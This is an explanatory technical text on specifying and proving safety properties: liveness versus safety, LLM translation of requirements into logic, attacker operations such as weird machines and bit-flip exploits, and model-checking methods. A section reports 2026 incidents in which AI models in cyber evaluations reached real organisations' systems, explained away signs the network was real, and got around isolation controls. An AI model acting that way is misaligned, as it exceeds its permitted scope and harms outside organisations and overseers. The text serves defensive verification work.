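The rule "every request is eventually answered" has no bad prefix, meaning that no finite trace breaks it, because an answer could still come later. No state can therefore count as the violation. Computer scientists call this kind of rule a liveness property. *Recognizing Safety and Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1986) shows how to split a property into a safety property and a liveness property that together are equivalent to the original, so engineers can deal with each separately.

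Designers have to deal with both safety and liveness. A payment system that refuses every request never makes an unapproved payment, so it satisfies the safety constraint, but it is useless. In a system with finitely many states, a violation of the liveness rule is a loop that the system can repeat forever without answering a request. Searching for such loops is generally harder than searching for individual states.

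Setting a deadline is often simpler. "Every request is answered within 30 days" is a safety property, because a request still unanswered on day 31 has already violated it. If the record counts the days a request has waited, V contains the states in which the request is unanswered and the count is above 30. The rule that the night-time locksmith's payment needed approval within 24 hours works the same way. But a deadline is a stronger promise than "eventually". A company whose only approver takes a long holiday may miss the deadline but still give its approval eventually.

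Confidentiality rules do not fit for a different reason. Suppose, for this example only, that each record also shows whether the request is *under investigation*, that a supplier can look up a request on a status page, and that the page must not reveal the investigation. If the page shows "delayed" for requests under investigation and "in progress" for the others, the system breaks the rule. Neither message is wrong by itself, and the violation appears only when one compares two traces in which the supplier did the same things but saw different pages.

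This requirement is called non-interference. *Software Verification of Hyperproperties Beyond k-Safety* (2022) explains that, in its simple form, it requires an outside observer to see the same output in any two traces that have the same public inputs. A rule that relates several traces is a hyperproperty. It is a k-safety property if every violation can be demonstrated with at most k finite traces. Demonstrating a violation takes one trace for an ordinary safety property and two for simple non-interference.

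Verifiers can still turn non-interference into a reachability question by running two copies of the system side by side. According to *Quantitative Information Flow as Safety and Liveness Hyperproperties* (2012), Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider proved that this technique, called self-composition, works for k-safety properties in general. For the status page, both copies start with the same public data and receive the same actions from the supplier, but the request is under investigation in only one of them. A state of the combined system is a pair of states, one from each copy, and V contains the pairs in which the two pages differ. Pairing the copies squares the number of states, so a system with a million states becomes one with a trillion.

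Even this doesn't cover every confidentiality rule. If a program makes random choices, two runs can differ in their output without leaking anything, yet simple non-interference would wrongly classify the program as insecure. Generalized non-interference instead requires that for any two traces, there is a third with the public inputs and outputs of the first and the secret inputs of the second. An observer of the first trace then can't rule out the secrets of the second. But finitely many traces can't show that the third is missing, since it might be one that nobody has looked at. Generalized non-interference is therefore not a k-safety property for any k, and checking it can't be reduced to plain reachability with any fixed number of copies of the program.

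### Conditions that no variable records

All of this assumes that the violation can be written as a condition on the system's variables. For the rule that an email assistant must not send personal data outside the company, V is well defined in principle, because the state contains the text of every email, but nobody can write down a test for which states belong to it. A customer's name might be personal data in one message and the name of a public company in another, and a message can identify somebody without naming them.

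One workaround is to record something easier. The company could label every file from its personnel and customer databases, copy the label to anything the assistant writes after reading such a file, and forbid sending labelled text outside the company. The label is an ordinary variable, so a designer can try to prove that no labelled email ever leaves the company. The rule will block many harmless emails and miss personal data from unlabelled sources.

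The other way is to have a language model read each email and set a variable, *contains personal data*. A proof can then rule out the violation "an email leaves although the language model marked it as personal". But the model can miss personal data, so the violation people care about, an email leaving with personal data in it, is only unlikely. A designer who reports such a proof should separate the proved claim, that no marked email leaves, from the measured rate at which the model marks emails wrongly.

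The payment record has the same gap, though it is harder to see. *Approved* means only that somebody pressed a button while logged in as a manager. The manager may not have read the invoice, and the person at the keyboard may not even have been the manager.

### Translating prose into logic

Even when the variables exist, someone has to translate the rule into a formula. Few people write temporal logic fluently, so language models are an obvious help. But if a model gets the formula wrong, a verifier can report "no violation found" for a system that breaks the rule.

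*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026), a systematic review of 38 studies, calls specification the bottleneck of the whole field. Its main evidence is that on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language-model translations into a planning language were semantically correct. This evidence is limited because it comes from older language models doing a rather specific task.

The benchmark in *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) contains 145,918 pairs of a text and its correct translation into PDDL, the standard language for planning problems. The problems come from three toy worlds in which robots stack blocks, carry balls between rooms or paint floor tiles. A PDDL problem has two files. The first lists the possible actions and their effects, and the second lists the objects, the starting state and the goal. The language models received the first file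 and had to write only the second. In the terms used here, they had to describe the initial states and a set of goal states, but not the operations or any safety constraint.

To judge an answer, a program turned it and the reference solution into graphs, filled in goal facts that the text left implicit, and checked whether some renaming of the objects made the graphs match. Without examples or extra training, GPT-4o wrote files that were valid PDDL 96.1% of the time and had a solution 94.4% of the time, but only 24.8% were correct. The 34.2% is for Gemma 2 27B, a smaller language model that the researchers had trained on the task, so the two ends of the range come from different models. Many of the errors were mundane. The language models kept declaring types for the objects, as other versions of these toy worlds do, although the supplied files had no types. Accuracy rose a lot when Zuo and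 colleagues ignored this mistake.

Newer language models have surpassed these results. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) tested models on 60 Planetarium problems per condition, with up to two rounds of repair. GPT-4.1-mini got 26.7% correct, or 41.7% with a worked example in the prompt. GPT-5.5 got 93.2% without the example and 98.3% with it, and Opus 4.7 got 100% in both conditions. On problems with durations and quantities, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 matched the reference solution in only 7% to 25% of cases, but that comparison also rejects some valid alternatives.

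*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) is more relevant to safety rules. Newcomb and Ochoa took 15 requirements from real software documents, had six language models translate each one five times, and judged all 450 formulas by hand. GPT 5.2 was right on the first attempt 83% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 81% and Claude Opus 4.5 75%. That is accurate enough for a first draft, but far too inaccurate to use without review. The most common errors were leaving out part of the requirement (32 cases) and formulating basic statements badly (29). In 23 cases, the formula could be true even when the system broke the rule.

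The worst results came from a short requirement that operators may override an automatic setting manually, except under two special conditions. Only 17% of first attempts were correct. A typical wrong formula was "always, if automatic selection is active and neither special condition holds, then override is permitted". An "if … then" statement counts as true whenever its first half is false. The first half of this formula is false under either special condition, so the formula is satisfied even if the system permits an override that the requirement forbids.

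The same mistake is possible with the payment rule. "The company may pay only what a manager has approved" could be mistranslated as "if a request is approved, the company may pay it", which a system that pays every request would satisfy. The correct version reverses the implication to "if the company pays a request, an approval is in force".

Asking the model again doesn't reliably catch such errors. Four of the six language models got the override requirement wrong in all five attempts, so agreement between attempts wouldn't have shown that the answer was right. A second language model isn't necessarily a good judge either. Rosa and colleagues checked 24 verdicts from a critic, a language model that compared translations with the original text, and agreed with 13. The critic had accepted three unfaithful translations and rejected eight faithful ones. The critic in their main experiments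 was GPT-4.1-mini. Newer models may well do better, but somebody would have to measure that, as they would for a language model that marks emails as personal.

People who can't read temporal logic can still judge traces, which are short sequences of events in the system, and a program can test a formula against their judgments. For the payment rule, four traces are enough to distinguish the three formulas considered here. The test must use a version of "pay" without its condition, so that the bad traces can occur. "Approve, pay, revoke" obeys the rule, while "pay", "pay, approve" and "approve, revoke, pay" all break it. The reversed "if … then" accepts all four. The original condition, "*paid* is yes and *approved* is no", rejects the three bad traces but also the good one. The latch classifies all four correctly.

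## Deciding which operations, actors and faults the claim covers

A violation is unreachable only relative to a list of operations that someone has to write. In the payment example, adding either "restore from backup" or "revoke approval" to the list made "paid, not approved" reachable. People often state the claim as "no valid sequence of operations leads to the violation", and most of the difficulty is in deciding which sequences count as valid.

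A safety claim should cover every operation that anyone or anything can make the system carry out, including operations the rules forbid. Suppose a company's staff handbook forbids clerks to edit the payment database directly, but the database accepts edits from any clerk's login. If the proof covers only the operations the handbook permits, it shows that clerks who follow the handbook can't produce an unapproved payment, but it doesn't rule out one produced by a clerk who ignores the handbook. An operation can be left out if something prevents the system from carrying it out, but not merely because a rule forbids it.

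### Where operations come from

The table starts from the two-fact record with "approve" and "pay" and adds one operation at a time. Each addition makes the state "paid, not approved" reachable.

| Source | Example of an operation | What follows from leaving it out |
|---|---|---|
| Users | A clerk copies an old request to start a new one, and the copy keeps *paid* at yes but resets *approved* to no | The proof covers only the ways of working that the designers expected |
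| Administrators | An administrator sets *paid* to yes with a database command | The claim holds only until an administrator uses this power |
| Other programs | The accounting software marks every request older than a year as paid | The proof is right about the payment program, but the record changes anyway |
| The environment | A supplier collects the money by direct debit, and the bank's message sets *paid* to yes | A violation can happen although nobody at the company did anything |
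| Attackers | A supplier types a database command into the box for the invoice number, and the database runs it | The proof covers only people who use the forms as intended |
| Hardware faults | A memory error changes *paid* from no to yes | The claim holds only while the memory keeps what the program stored |
| Maintenance and recovery | A technician restores an old backup | The claim may fail during a repair, when staff are least likely to notice |

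Maintenance deserves particular suspicion because repairing a damaged record often means writing values that normal operations would reject, so repair tools tend to bypass the gates that a proof relies on. Administrators can also grant new rights, which changes the list itself. "Proving unreachability in systems that move in discrete steps" covers this separate problem.

The environment's steps count like any others, even though nobody chooses them. If the wind can push the robot on the grid one step south, two gusts take it from its start at (0, 5) to (0, 3), on the edge of the danger zone.

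An attacker can also combine roles. If a claim depends on clerks and managers being different people, the list of actors has to include a single thief with both passwords.

A designer can't cover every imaginable operation, actor and fault, because an administrator who can write any value to the database can always produce the violation. The company can take that power away or make a narrower claim, such as "unreachable unless an administrator edits the database directly". The narrower claim is still useful because the company then knows whose actions to log.

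Assuming too many operations is safer than assuming too few, because adding operations never shrinks the reachable set. A proof that holds against an attacker with many operations also holds against any attacker limited to some of them.

### Software as the imitation of an intended machine

Some operations are hard to list because nobody designed them. The security researcher Thomas Dullien explains where they come from in *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* (2017). A programmer wants a machine with certain states and certain steps between them, which Dullien calls the intended finite-state machine. This machine has no bugs by definition. The programmer has only a general-purpose computer, so he writes software that makes it imitate the intended machine.

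Dullien's example is a machine that stores pairs of passwords and secrets sent by users. When somebody sends the password again, the machine outputs the secret and deletes the pair. It holds at most 5,000 pairs, and every password and secret is a nonzero 32-bit number. The security property is that an attacker who doesn't know a password can do no better than guess it, so n exchanges with the machine give a chance of at most n/2³² of getting the secret.

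The computer that imitates this machine has 65,536 memory cells of 32 bits each, and therefore 2²⁰⁹⁷¹⁵² possible memory contents. The intended machine has fewer than 2³²⁰⁰⁰⁰ states. Part of the difference is harmless, because the same pairs can sit in memory in many different orders. Dullien sorts the computer's states into three groups:

- A *sane* state represents a state of the intended machine.
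- A *transitory* state occurs partway through an intended step, for example when the program has stored a password but not yet its secret. Whatever input arrives, the computer goes on to the intended next state, and it outputs nothing before it gets there.
- A *weird* state is any other state. It has no meaning in terms of the intended machine.

A program usually can't detect that the computer is in a weird state, so it keeps running its ordinary instructions. The programmer wrote those instructions for sane states, and running them in a weird state usually produces another weird state. But in the two-fact payment record, the ordinary "approve" operation hides the error by turning the unintended "paid, not approved" into "paid, approved".

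In a larger program, each input determines which instructions run next, so someone who controls the inputs can use the program's own instructions to move the computer from one weird state to another. In effect, they are programming a computer that nobody meant to build, which security researchers call a weird machine. *What are Weird Machines?*, a page at Dartmouth College, traces the term to a 2009 talk. Dullien defines exploitation as choosing a suitable sane state, getting the computer from there into a weird state, and then sending inputs that break a security property.

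### What an attacker can do with one flipped bit

Dullien compares two programs that imitate the same secret-keeping machine. The attacker may stop either program once, at any moment, and flip one bit of memory anywhere except in the first seven cells, which stand for the processor's registers. One program keeps its password-secret pairs in a plain array and searches it from the beginning. The other is faster and uses linked lists, in which each entry has three cells that hold a password, a secret and the address of the next entry.

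The attacker can break the linked-list program. He first stores and retrieves some pairs of his own, so that his entries lie next to the victim's in memory. Then he flips the last bit of an address, which raises it by one, and the program starts reading the next entry one cell too late. It now treats one of the attacker's secrets as a password and an address as the secret. When the attacker sends that "password", the program outputs the address and deletes the misread entry. The deletion overwrites the victim's password with a number the attacker can predict. He sends that number and receives the victim's secret. The program ran only its own instructions, so a defence that just checks whether an attacker has diverted the program to other code would not have detected the attack.

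The array contains no addresses, so a flipped bit can only change a stored number. Dullien lists the possible results in the slides of an earlier talk, *Understanding the fundamentals of attacks* (2016). The flip may alter a stored password or secret, which doesn't help the attacker learn the victim's secret. It may put a password into an empty slot, in which case the machine returns a zero for that password and clears the slot. Or it may put a secret into an empty slot, which the machine still treats as empty and later overwrites.

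The paper proves more generally that, with at most 10,000 extra exchanges to fill and empty slots, an attacker without the flip can get anything from the array program that an attacker with the flip can get. Each exchange is one guess at a 32-bit password, so the flip raises the chance of success by no more than about two in a million.

The talk distinguishes two properties that people easily confuse. A program is provably correct if software alone can never bring the computer into a weird state. It is non-exploitable if every weird state that a given attacker can reach "resolves" to a harmless sane state. The linked-list program could be provably correct and would still be exploitable by an attacker who can flip a bit. To prove a program unexploitable, one needs:

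1. a definition of the intended machine and its security property;
2. an exact description of what the attacker can do;
3. a complete list of the weird states this attacker can enter;
4. an argument for each of them that no later input leads to a violation of the property.

Making the list complete is the hardest part. The talk omits the case in which a flip makes two stored passwords equal, which the paper covers, and the paper's list has no separate entry for a flip in an empty slot, which the talk covers. Neither omission helps the attacker, but the lists differ even for an array program of only 45 lines.

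The definition of reachability can cover a limited number of faults without new theory. For the payment record, one could add a latch, *flip used*, and an operation, "flip a bit", which changes any one stored bit and sets the latch to yes. The operation works only while the latch is at no. "Unreachable with at most one flipped bit" then means that no violation state is reachable in this larger system. Replacing the latch with a counter would allow for two flips or ten.

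### Impossible at one level, unreachable at the level below

The single status field, which made "paid, not approved" impossible, is itself stored in memory. Suppose the program uses two bits for it: 00 for requested, 01 for approved and 10 for paid. Memory can also hold the fourth pattern, 11, which matches no status in the field. A fourth status is therefore impossible for a programmer who works with the field, but only unreachable in memory, because none of the program's instructions writes 11.

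A lower level can have more operations, as well as more states, than the level above it. *Weird Machines as Insecure Compilation* (Paykin, Mertens and colleagues, 2019) compares a program in its original language with its compiled version. Let V be a piece of the original program and V↓ its compiled version. An attacker's code A is an exploit if joining it to V↓ produces behavior that no code C in the original language could produce when joined to V.

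Their example from Java concerns a private field, which is data that only code inside the same class can use, including code in a class nested within it. The Java virtual machine, which runs the compiled code, did not support nested classes, so the compiler added a function that gave access to the field. As recently as Java 8, the compiler rejected any Java program that called this function from elsewhere, but someone writing code for the virtual machine by hand could call it. A proof about all possible Java programs would have been correct but would not have covered that attacker.

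The supplier who types a database command into the invoice box exploits a similar gap. The designer thinks of a query with a blank for a number, but the program pastes whatever the supplier typed into a line of text, and the database interprets the whole line.

Bangert and colleagues (2013) showed in *The Page-Fault Weird Machine* that a processor can compute without executing any instructions, so a claim that covers only instructions can miss some computations. They describe trust in a system as assurance that certain computations can't happen, and note that analysts usually assume a fixed set of possible computations without saying so.

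A fault in physical memory can give a program an operation that appears in no programming manual. In 2014 researchers described a fault, now known as Rowhammer, in which a program that repeatedly accesses one row of a memory chip can flip bits in neighbouring rows, even without permission to write to them. A year later, Dullien and Mark Seaborn used Rowhammer to take over the core of an operating system. According to Dullien, many computer scientists had been convinced that attackers could not make meaningful use of such random flips.

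With the two-bit status, one flip can turn 00 into 10, which marks an unapproved request as "paid" without running the gate on "pay". The company could instead store the status in three bits, with 000 for requested, 011 for approved and 101 for paid. Any two of these codes differ in two places, so a single flip always produces an unassigned pattern, and the program can stop as soon as it reads one. Two flips in the same status could still turn "requested" into "paid". Dullien likewise prefers defences that detect large classes of weird states and shut the program down quickly, because attackers can often work around a defence that blocks only one technique.

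The list of operations keeps growing until it reaches the level of physical law, which is where nuclear regulators prefer to base a claim. Almost no claims about software go down that far. A software claim usually has to stop at a higher level and assume that the level below works as described. Readers can judge the claim only if its author states both the level and the assumption.

### The network connection in Anthropic's evaluations

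In 2026 an assumption of this kind turned out to be false. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tests how well they can attack computer systems with exercises in fictional networks. It told the models that these networks were simulations without internet access, but some of the machines could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the exercises. The list of operations left out "connect to an outside system", but the exercises were harmless only if the models really couldn't do this, and telling them they had no internet access didn't prevent it.

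Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that a review of 141,006 runs found three incidents in which a model gained access to real organisations' systems. On 9 September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) disclosed a fourth, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The July review had covered only runs in which Anthropic believed a model could have had internet access, and it had missed some of those runs. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar or greater severity.

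The two documents give the same account of the open connection but explain the models' behaviour differently. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning a fault in the models' own aims or judgment. It said the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that everything they found was part of the simulation. By September, Anthropic regretted making such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what the models had written. It now found that the models had reasoned with bias, explaining away signs that the network was real, and had pursued the task recklessly.

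The evidence is clearest for Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic showed separate copies of this model the results of its actions one at a time, and the copies classified 79% of the results as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly reached that conclusion in its written reasoning for only about 1% of its actions.

Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents, so the missing operation is still enough to explain how they were possible. The September findings undermine a second assumption, that a model which unexpectedly reaches the real internet will notice and stop. When Anthropic replayed parts of the incident and inserted a reminder of which systems were in scope, Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% if it came three turns earlier. Such a reminder makes an operation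 less likely but does not remove it, as closing the connection would. In a simulated version of the exercise, the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 still took seriously harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a related incident in which models got around controls that were supposed to isolate them from the internet. A list of operations can therefore be wrong even when nobody has left a connection open by mistake.

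### Writing down assumptions that a test can refute

In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company admits that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks its partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation, first by analysing the configuration and then by having the model they are about to test try to break out. The model does this without internet access and under close human supervision, ideally inside a second isolated environment, and has instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. Anthropic also asks partners to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access").

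The same approach works for other assumptions if they are specific enough. "The environment is isolated" is too vague for anyone to know which test to run. A better version names the actor, the operation and whatever is supposed to prevent it. The table applies this to a test environment for AI agents and to the versions of the payment system described above.

| Assumption | Test that would refute it | When to repeat it |
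|---|---|---|
| No machine the agent can use can connect to an outside address, because the firewall blocks outgoing traffic | From each of these machines, try to contact an outside server that the testers control | Before every run, and regularly during long ones |
| No clerk can change *paid* except through "pay", because the database rejects other edits | Log in as a clerk and try to edit a test record directly | After every change to permissions |
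| "Restore from backup" never loads a payment without an approval, because it checks each copy | Restore a copy prepared with *paid* at yes and *approved* at no | After every change to the restore function |
| One flipped bit can't turn "requested" into "paid", because the program stops at meaningless patterns | On a test machine, flip each bit of a stored status in turn | After every change to the storage format |
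| Nobody can both approve and pay a request, because the two roles use separate accounts | Look for people who have access to both kinds of account | Whenever somebody joins, leaves or changes jobs |

The network test is an example of a check that can itself go wrong. It has to run from where the agent's actions run, since a test from an engineer's laptop doesn't show what the machines in the exercise can reach. It also has to cover the other machines the agent can control, because any of them might have a connection that the agent's own machine lacks. Testers should try several routes, because a firewall that blocks websites may still let through other kinds of traffic, or allow requests to an internal service that can reach the internet. They should also deliberately open a connection once, under supervision and with no agent running, to confirm that the test detects it, since a broken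 test could also report that the network is closed.

Failed attempts don't prove the assumption, because the next one might use a route nobody tried. Testers also need to analyse the configuration. The analysis can cover every route in the configuration, and the active test can reveal that the machines don't behave as configured.

No test can prove some assumptions, such as that two bits in the same status will never flip before the program next reads it. The company can measure how often memory errors occur and record the rate next to the claim, which then holds only with a certain probability. If a test shows that something the list rules out can happen, the company has to remove the operation and test again, or add it to the list and redo the proof.

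## Proving unreachability in systems that move in discrete steps

Once a designer has defined the violation and the operations, someone must still prove that no sequence of operations leads to the violation. For systems that move in discrete steps, such as software, the two basic methods are search and induction. Search explores the states reachable from the start until it finds a violation or runs out of new states. Induction uses a statement that is true at the start, that no operation can make false, and that rules out the violation. Programs that do this automatically, called verifiers or model checkers, often combine the two.

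### An approval that changes after the check

The example here changes one thing about the payment system. So far, "pay" has looked at the approval itself at the moment of payment. Suppose the company now checks its requests in the afternoon and pays them at night. A new operation, "check", records that a request had an approval, and "pay" relies on that record. The formal model of one request has three bits, all 0 at the start:

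- a is 1 while an approval is in force.
- k is 1 when the request has passed the check.
- b is the latch, which turns to 1 if an unapproved payment takes place.

The model leaves out *paid*, because the latch already records what the rule is about.

| Operation | Works only if | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| approve | (always works) | a becomes 1 |
| revoke | (always works) | a becomes 0 |
| check | a = 1 | k becomes 1 |
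| pay | k = 1 | b becomes 1 if a = 0; k becomes 0 |

Three digits represent each state, giving the values of a, k and b in that order. For example, in state 010, the request has passed the check but has no approval in force. The violation set V contains the four states that end in 1.

Breadth-first search finds the reachable states layer by layer, in order of how many operations they need. Here each layer adds exactly one state:

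| Operations so far | New state | Last operation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000 | (start) |
| 1 | 100 | approve |
| 2 | 110 | check |
| 3 | 010 | revoke |
| 4 | 001 | pay |
| 5 | 101 | approve |
| 6 | 111 | check |
| 7 | 011 | revoke |

The violation takes four operations: a manager approves the request, the request passes the check in the afternoon, the manager revokes the approval, and the company still pays at night. Because the search goes layer by layer, this is the shortest violation. Programmers call this kind of fault a time-of-check to time-of-use error. The Therac-25 had a similar fault, in which part of its software kept using the old beam settings after an operator had corrected the treatment type.

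A tool would normally stop at 001 and report the trace. If it continues, it finds that all eight states are reachable.

One repair is to make "revoke" set both a and k to 0. This replaces the step from 110 to 010 with one from 110 to 000, so the search has to start again. It now finds only 000, 100 and 110. All nine possible steps from these states end in one of the three. No trace of any length can leave this set, so the violation is unreachable.

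### Finding a statement that every operation preserves

An inductive invariant gives the same result without a list of states. The obvious candidate, "b = 0", is true in all three reachable states of the repaired system but is not inductive. The induction step has to consider every state in which b is 0. One of these is 010, and "Pay" leads from it to 001, where b is 1. The system never enters 010, but "b = 0" does not exclude it.

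The remedy is to prove something stronger: b = 0, and if k = 1 then a = 1. This is true at the start, and each operation preserves it:

- "Approve" sets a to 1, so the second part holds whatever k is.
- "Revoke" sets k to 0, so the second part no longer requires anything of a.
- "Check" sets k to 1, but it works only if a is already 1.
- "Pay" works only if k is 1. The statement guarantees that a is then 1 too, so b stays 0.

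In the unrepaired system, "revoke" fails this test because it leads from 110, where the statement is true, to 010, where it is false. A failed proof like this often shows a designer which operation to look at.

If a violation is unreachable, some inductive invariant rules it out, since "the state is reachable" is one. The hard part is finding one short enough to write down and simple enough to check. In the repaired example, the strengthened statement describes exactly the three reachable states, but an invariant may also describe a larger set, called an over-approximation. For example, the invariant for the robot that moves north or southeast was that its coordinates add up to at least 5. That is also true at (−1, 10), which the robot can't reach because its first coordinate never falls.

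Induction can also cover systems too large to search. A company with 1,000 open requests has 2³⁰⁰⁰ combinations of these bits, but if each operation affects only one request, the same four checks prove the rule for all 1,000 requests.

2-induction can also prove the plain statement "b = 0", by assuming it for two states in a row. It requires that b is 0 in the first two states of every trace and that, whenever b is 0 in two consecutive states, it is also 0 in the next. The only state from which b can turn from 0 to 1 is 010, so a counterexample would need a state that leads to 010. The repaired system has none, because "approve" and "check" both end with a at 1, while "revoke" and "pay" both end with k at 0. The proof therefore succeeds without the extra condition on k. In the unrepaired system, 110 leads to 010, so the proof correctly fails.

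Whether the proof works depends on how the model treats refused operations. Suppose a refused operation counts as a step that changes nothing. The system refuses "check" in 010, so 010 leads to itself, and the proof fails on the sequence 010, 010, 001. Assuming "b = 0" for more consecutive states would not help, because the sequence can repeat 010 as often as necessary. Tools can avoid the problem by considering only sequences without repeated states. The general method is called k-induction, where k is the number of consecutive states and is unrelated to the bit k in the example.

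### When there are too many states to list

Suppose each payment record also has 37 bits for the amount, the date and the supplier. That makes 40 bits and 2⁴⁰ states, about 1.1 trillion. A program that examines a million states per second would need almost 13 days for all of them. With 60 bits it would need more than 36,000 years. Computer scientists call this growth "state explosion". A search visits only the reachable states, which may be far fewer, but their number usually grows exponentially too.

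The simplest alternative is to search backward, from the violation towards the start. In the repaired three-bit system, only 010 leads into V from outside, and nothing leads to 010, so the search ends after one state. In the unrepaired system, the search goes from 010 back through 110 and 100 to the start, 000, and finds the same four-step violation. Backward search works well when few states lead to the violation, but when many do, it can spend most of its time on states that the system never enters.

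Either search can handle whole sets of states at once if a formula represents each set. In the 40-bit record, the formula "b = 1" stands for about 550 billion states. Symbolic model checkers store such formulas compactly, often as binary decision diagrams, which are charts of yes/no questions about the bits, with identical parts stored only once. They then compute the formula for the next layer of the search from the formula for the current layer. How well this works depends on the system. A diagram's size can vary enormously with the order of the questions, and for multiplication it grows exponentially with the number of bits, whatever the order.

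Bounded model checking gives up on covering traces of every length. To look for a violation after exactly four operations, a tool writes one formula:

Start(s₀) ∧ Step(s₀, s₁) ∧ Step(s₁, s₂) ∧ Step(s₂, s₃) ∧ Step(s₃, s₄) ∧ Violation(s₄)

Here Start(s₀) means that s₀ is an initial state, and Step(s, s′) means that some operation leads from s to s′. A SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true, then searches for states that satisfy the formula. For the unrepaired system, the formulas for up to three operations have no solution, but the formula for four does, and that solution is the violation. For the repaired system, the formula has no solution for any number of operations. However, a tool that stops after checking 50 operations has not ruled out a violation at the 51st.

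The fault behind the Therac-25 overdose at Yakima appeared only on every 256th pass through the setup routine, so a bounded check of 200 passes would have missed it. A bounded check is a complete proof only if the bound is at least as long as the shortest route to every reachable state. With eight states, seven operations are always enough, and the unrepaired example needs all seven to reach 011. With 40 bits, the limit is about 1.1 trillion operations. Many systems need far fewer, but relying on a smaller bound requires a proof that it is enough.

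IC3, which Aaron Bradley introduced in 2011, builds an inductive invariant out of small pieces. Its other common name is property-directed reachability, or PDR. For each number of steps, it maintains a statement that is true of every state reachable within that many steps, and it strengthens these statements whenever a solver finds a problem. Slightly simplified, a run on the repaired example goes like this:

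1. The first guess is "b = 0".
2. A solver looks for a state that satisfies the guess but leads to a violation, and finds 010.
3. The solver looks for an allowed state that leads to 010, and finds none.
4. The tool could now exclude just 010, but it first tries to exclude more. The argument in step 3 needs only a = 0 and k = 1, so the tool excludes every state with those values. This adds the condition "if k = 1 then a = 1".
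5. The solver confirms that every operation preserves the strengthened statement, which completes the proof.

In the unrepaired system, step 3 finds 110 instead, then 100, then the start, and the tool reports the violation. IC3 never has to write a long formula like the one for bounded model checking, because each question concerns a single step. The generalisation in step 4 makes the method practical for large systems. In the 40-bit record, for example, one short condition excludes all of the about 275 billion states with a = 0 and k = 1.

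Abstraction makes the system itself smaller. A tool can ignore the 37 bits for the amount, date and supplier and keep only a, k and b. Where the ignored bits could affect an operation, the smaller model allows every outcome that some value of those bits could produce. Each trace of the full system then has a counterpart in the smaller model, so if the smaller model has no violation, the full system has none either.

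An abstraction that hides too much produces false alarms. Suppose the tool also hides the bit a. "Check" now seems possible at the start, because a might be 1, and "pay" seems able to set the latch, because a might be 0. The smaller model therefore contains the violation "check, pay", but the repaired system can't do this, because its "check" needs an approval that would still be in force when "pay" runs. In counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR), the tool tests each alarm on the full model. If the alarm is false, the tool restores enough detail to exclude it, in this case a, and searches again.

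### What tools could solve in 2025 and 2026

Researchers compare these tools in regular competitions. According to *Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025 (13th Edition)* (Preiner, Froleyks and Biere, 2025), the best tool on models of single bits, rIC3, solved 274 of 330 safety tasks within an hour each, on machines with 16 processor cores. It proved the violation unreachable in 175 of them and found a violation in the other 99. Its success rate on typical circuits would be higher than this 83%, because the organisers had already removed 3,491 tasks that every participant solved within ten seconds.

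A bug in a verifier can produce a wrong proof, so the competition requires certificates for the results on these tasks. The certificate for a violation is a trace that another program can replay, and the certificate for a proof is evidence that a separate checker can test, much as one can check "b = 0, and if k = 1 then a = 1" without knowing how anyone found it. Froleyks, Yu and colleagues found in *Introducing Certificates to the Hardware Model Checking Competition* that the certificates were compact and took little computation to verify. In the 2025 bit-level tracks, which also included liveness tasks, the tools ran for 900 hours in total and the checkers for 33. The checkers rejected 9 of 992 certificates for proofs.

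Unreachability is harder to prove for software. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) describes a competition with 14,375 reachability tasks for C programs. In each task, the verifier must determine whether a program can ever call a particular function, which represents the violation. The function is unreachable in 11,308 of the tasks and reachable in 3,067, according to the competition's results page (SV-COMP, 2026). The winner, CPAchecker, solved 8,053 tasks, or 56%, given 15 minutes of processor time per task.

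That figure depends on the scoring rules. For most of these tasks, an answer counts only if another program confirms the evidence for it. The runner-up, ESBMC-kind, gave 9,729 correct answers, more than CPAchecker, but a quarter of them remained unconfirmed. One set of tasks comes from real software, such as Linux device drivers, and also covers properties other than reachability. The tool that solved the most tasks in that set solved 1,920 of 4,394.

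Neither CPAchecker nor ESBMC-kind gave a wrong proof on the reachability tasks. In the category for programs whose parts run at the same time, the third-placed tool, iekke, solved 2,473 of 3,124 tasks but declared 22 faulty programs correct. The competition deducts 32 points for a wrong proof and awards 2 for a correct one. That weighting seems about right for safety claims. A designer who relies on a verifier's "no violation" should ask for a certificate and have a different program check it.

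### When commands can pass on rights

All the examples so far have a fixed number of bits, so a search must end. Access rights are different, because people can create new accounts and files without limit and pass on rights to them. Gaining a right can also let someone perform new operations. To account for this, the model includes the rights in the state and treats granting a right as an operation like any other. The company can then check, for example, whether a clerk could ever obtain the right to approve payments.

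Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, studied this question in a simple model. The state is a table with a row for each subject, such as a user or a running program, and a column for each object, such as a file or another subject. Each cell lists the rights that the subject has to the object. A command tests whether certain cells contain certain rights. If they do, it makes a fixed series of basic changes, each of which enters or deletes a right, or creates or destroys a subject or object. For example, one command lets the owner of a file give somebody else the right to read it.

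A right leaks if a command enters it into a cell that did not contain it. Not every leak is bad, since people share files on purpose. Harrison and colleagues therefore suggest removing the trusted subjects from the table before asking whether a right can leak. Otherwise the answer for the payment system would always be yes, because a manager could give a clerk the right to approve.

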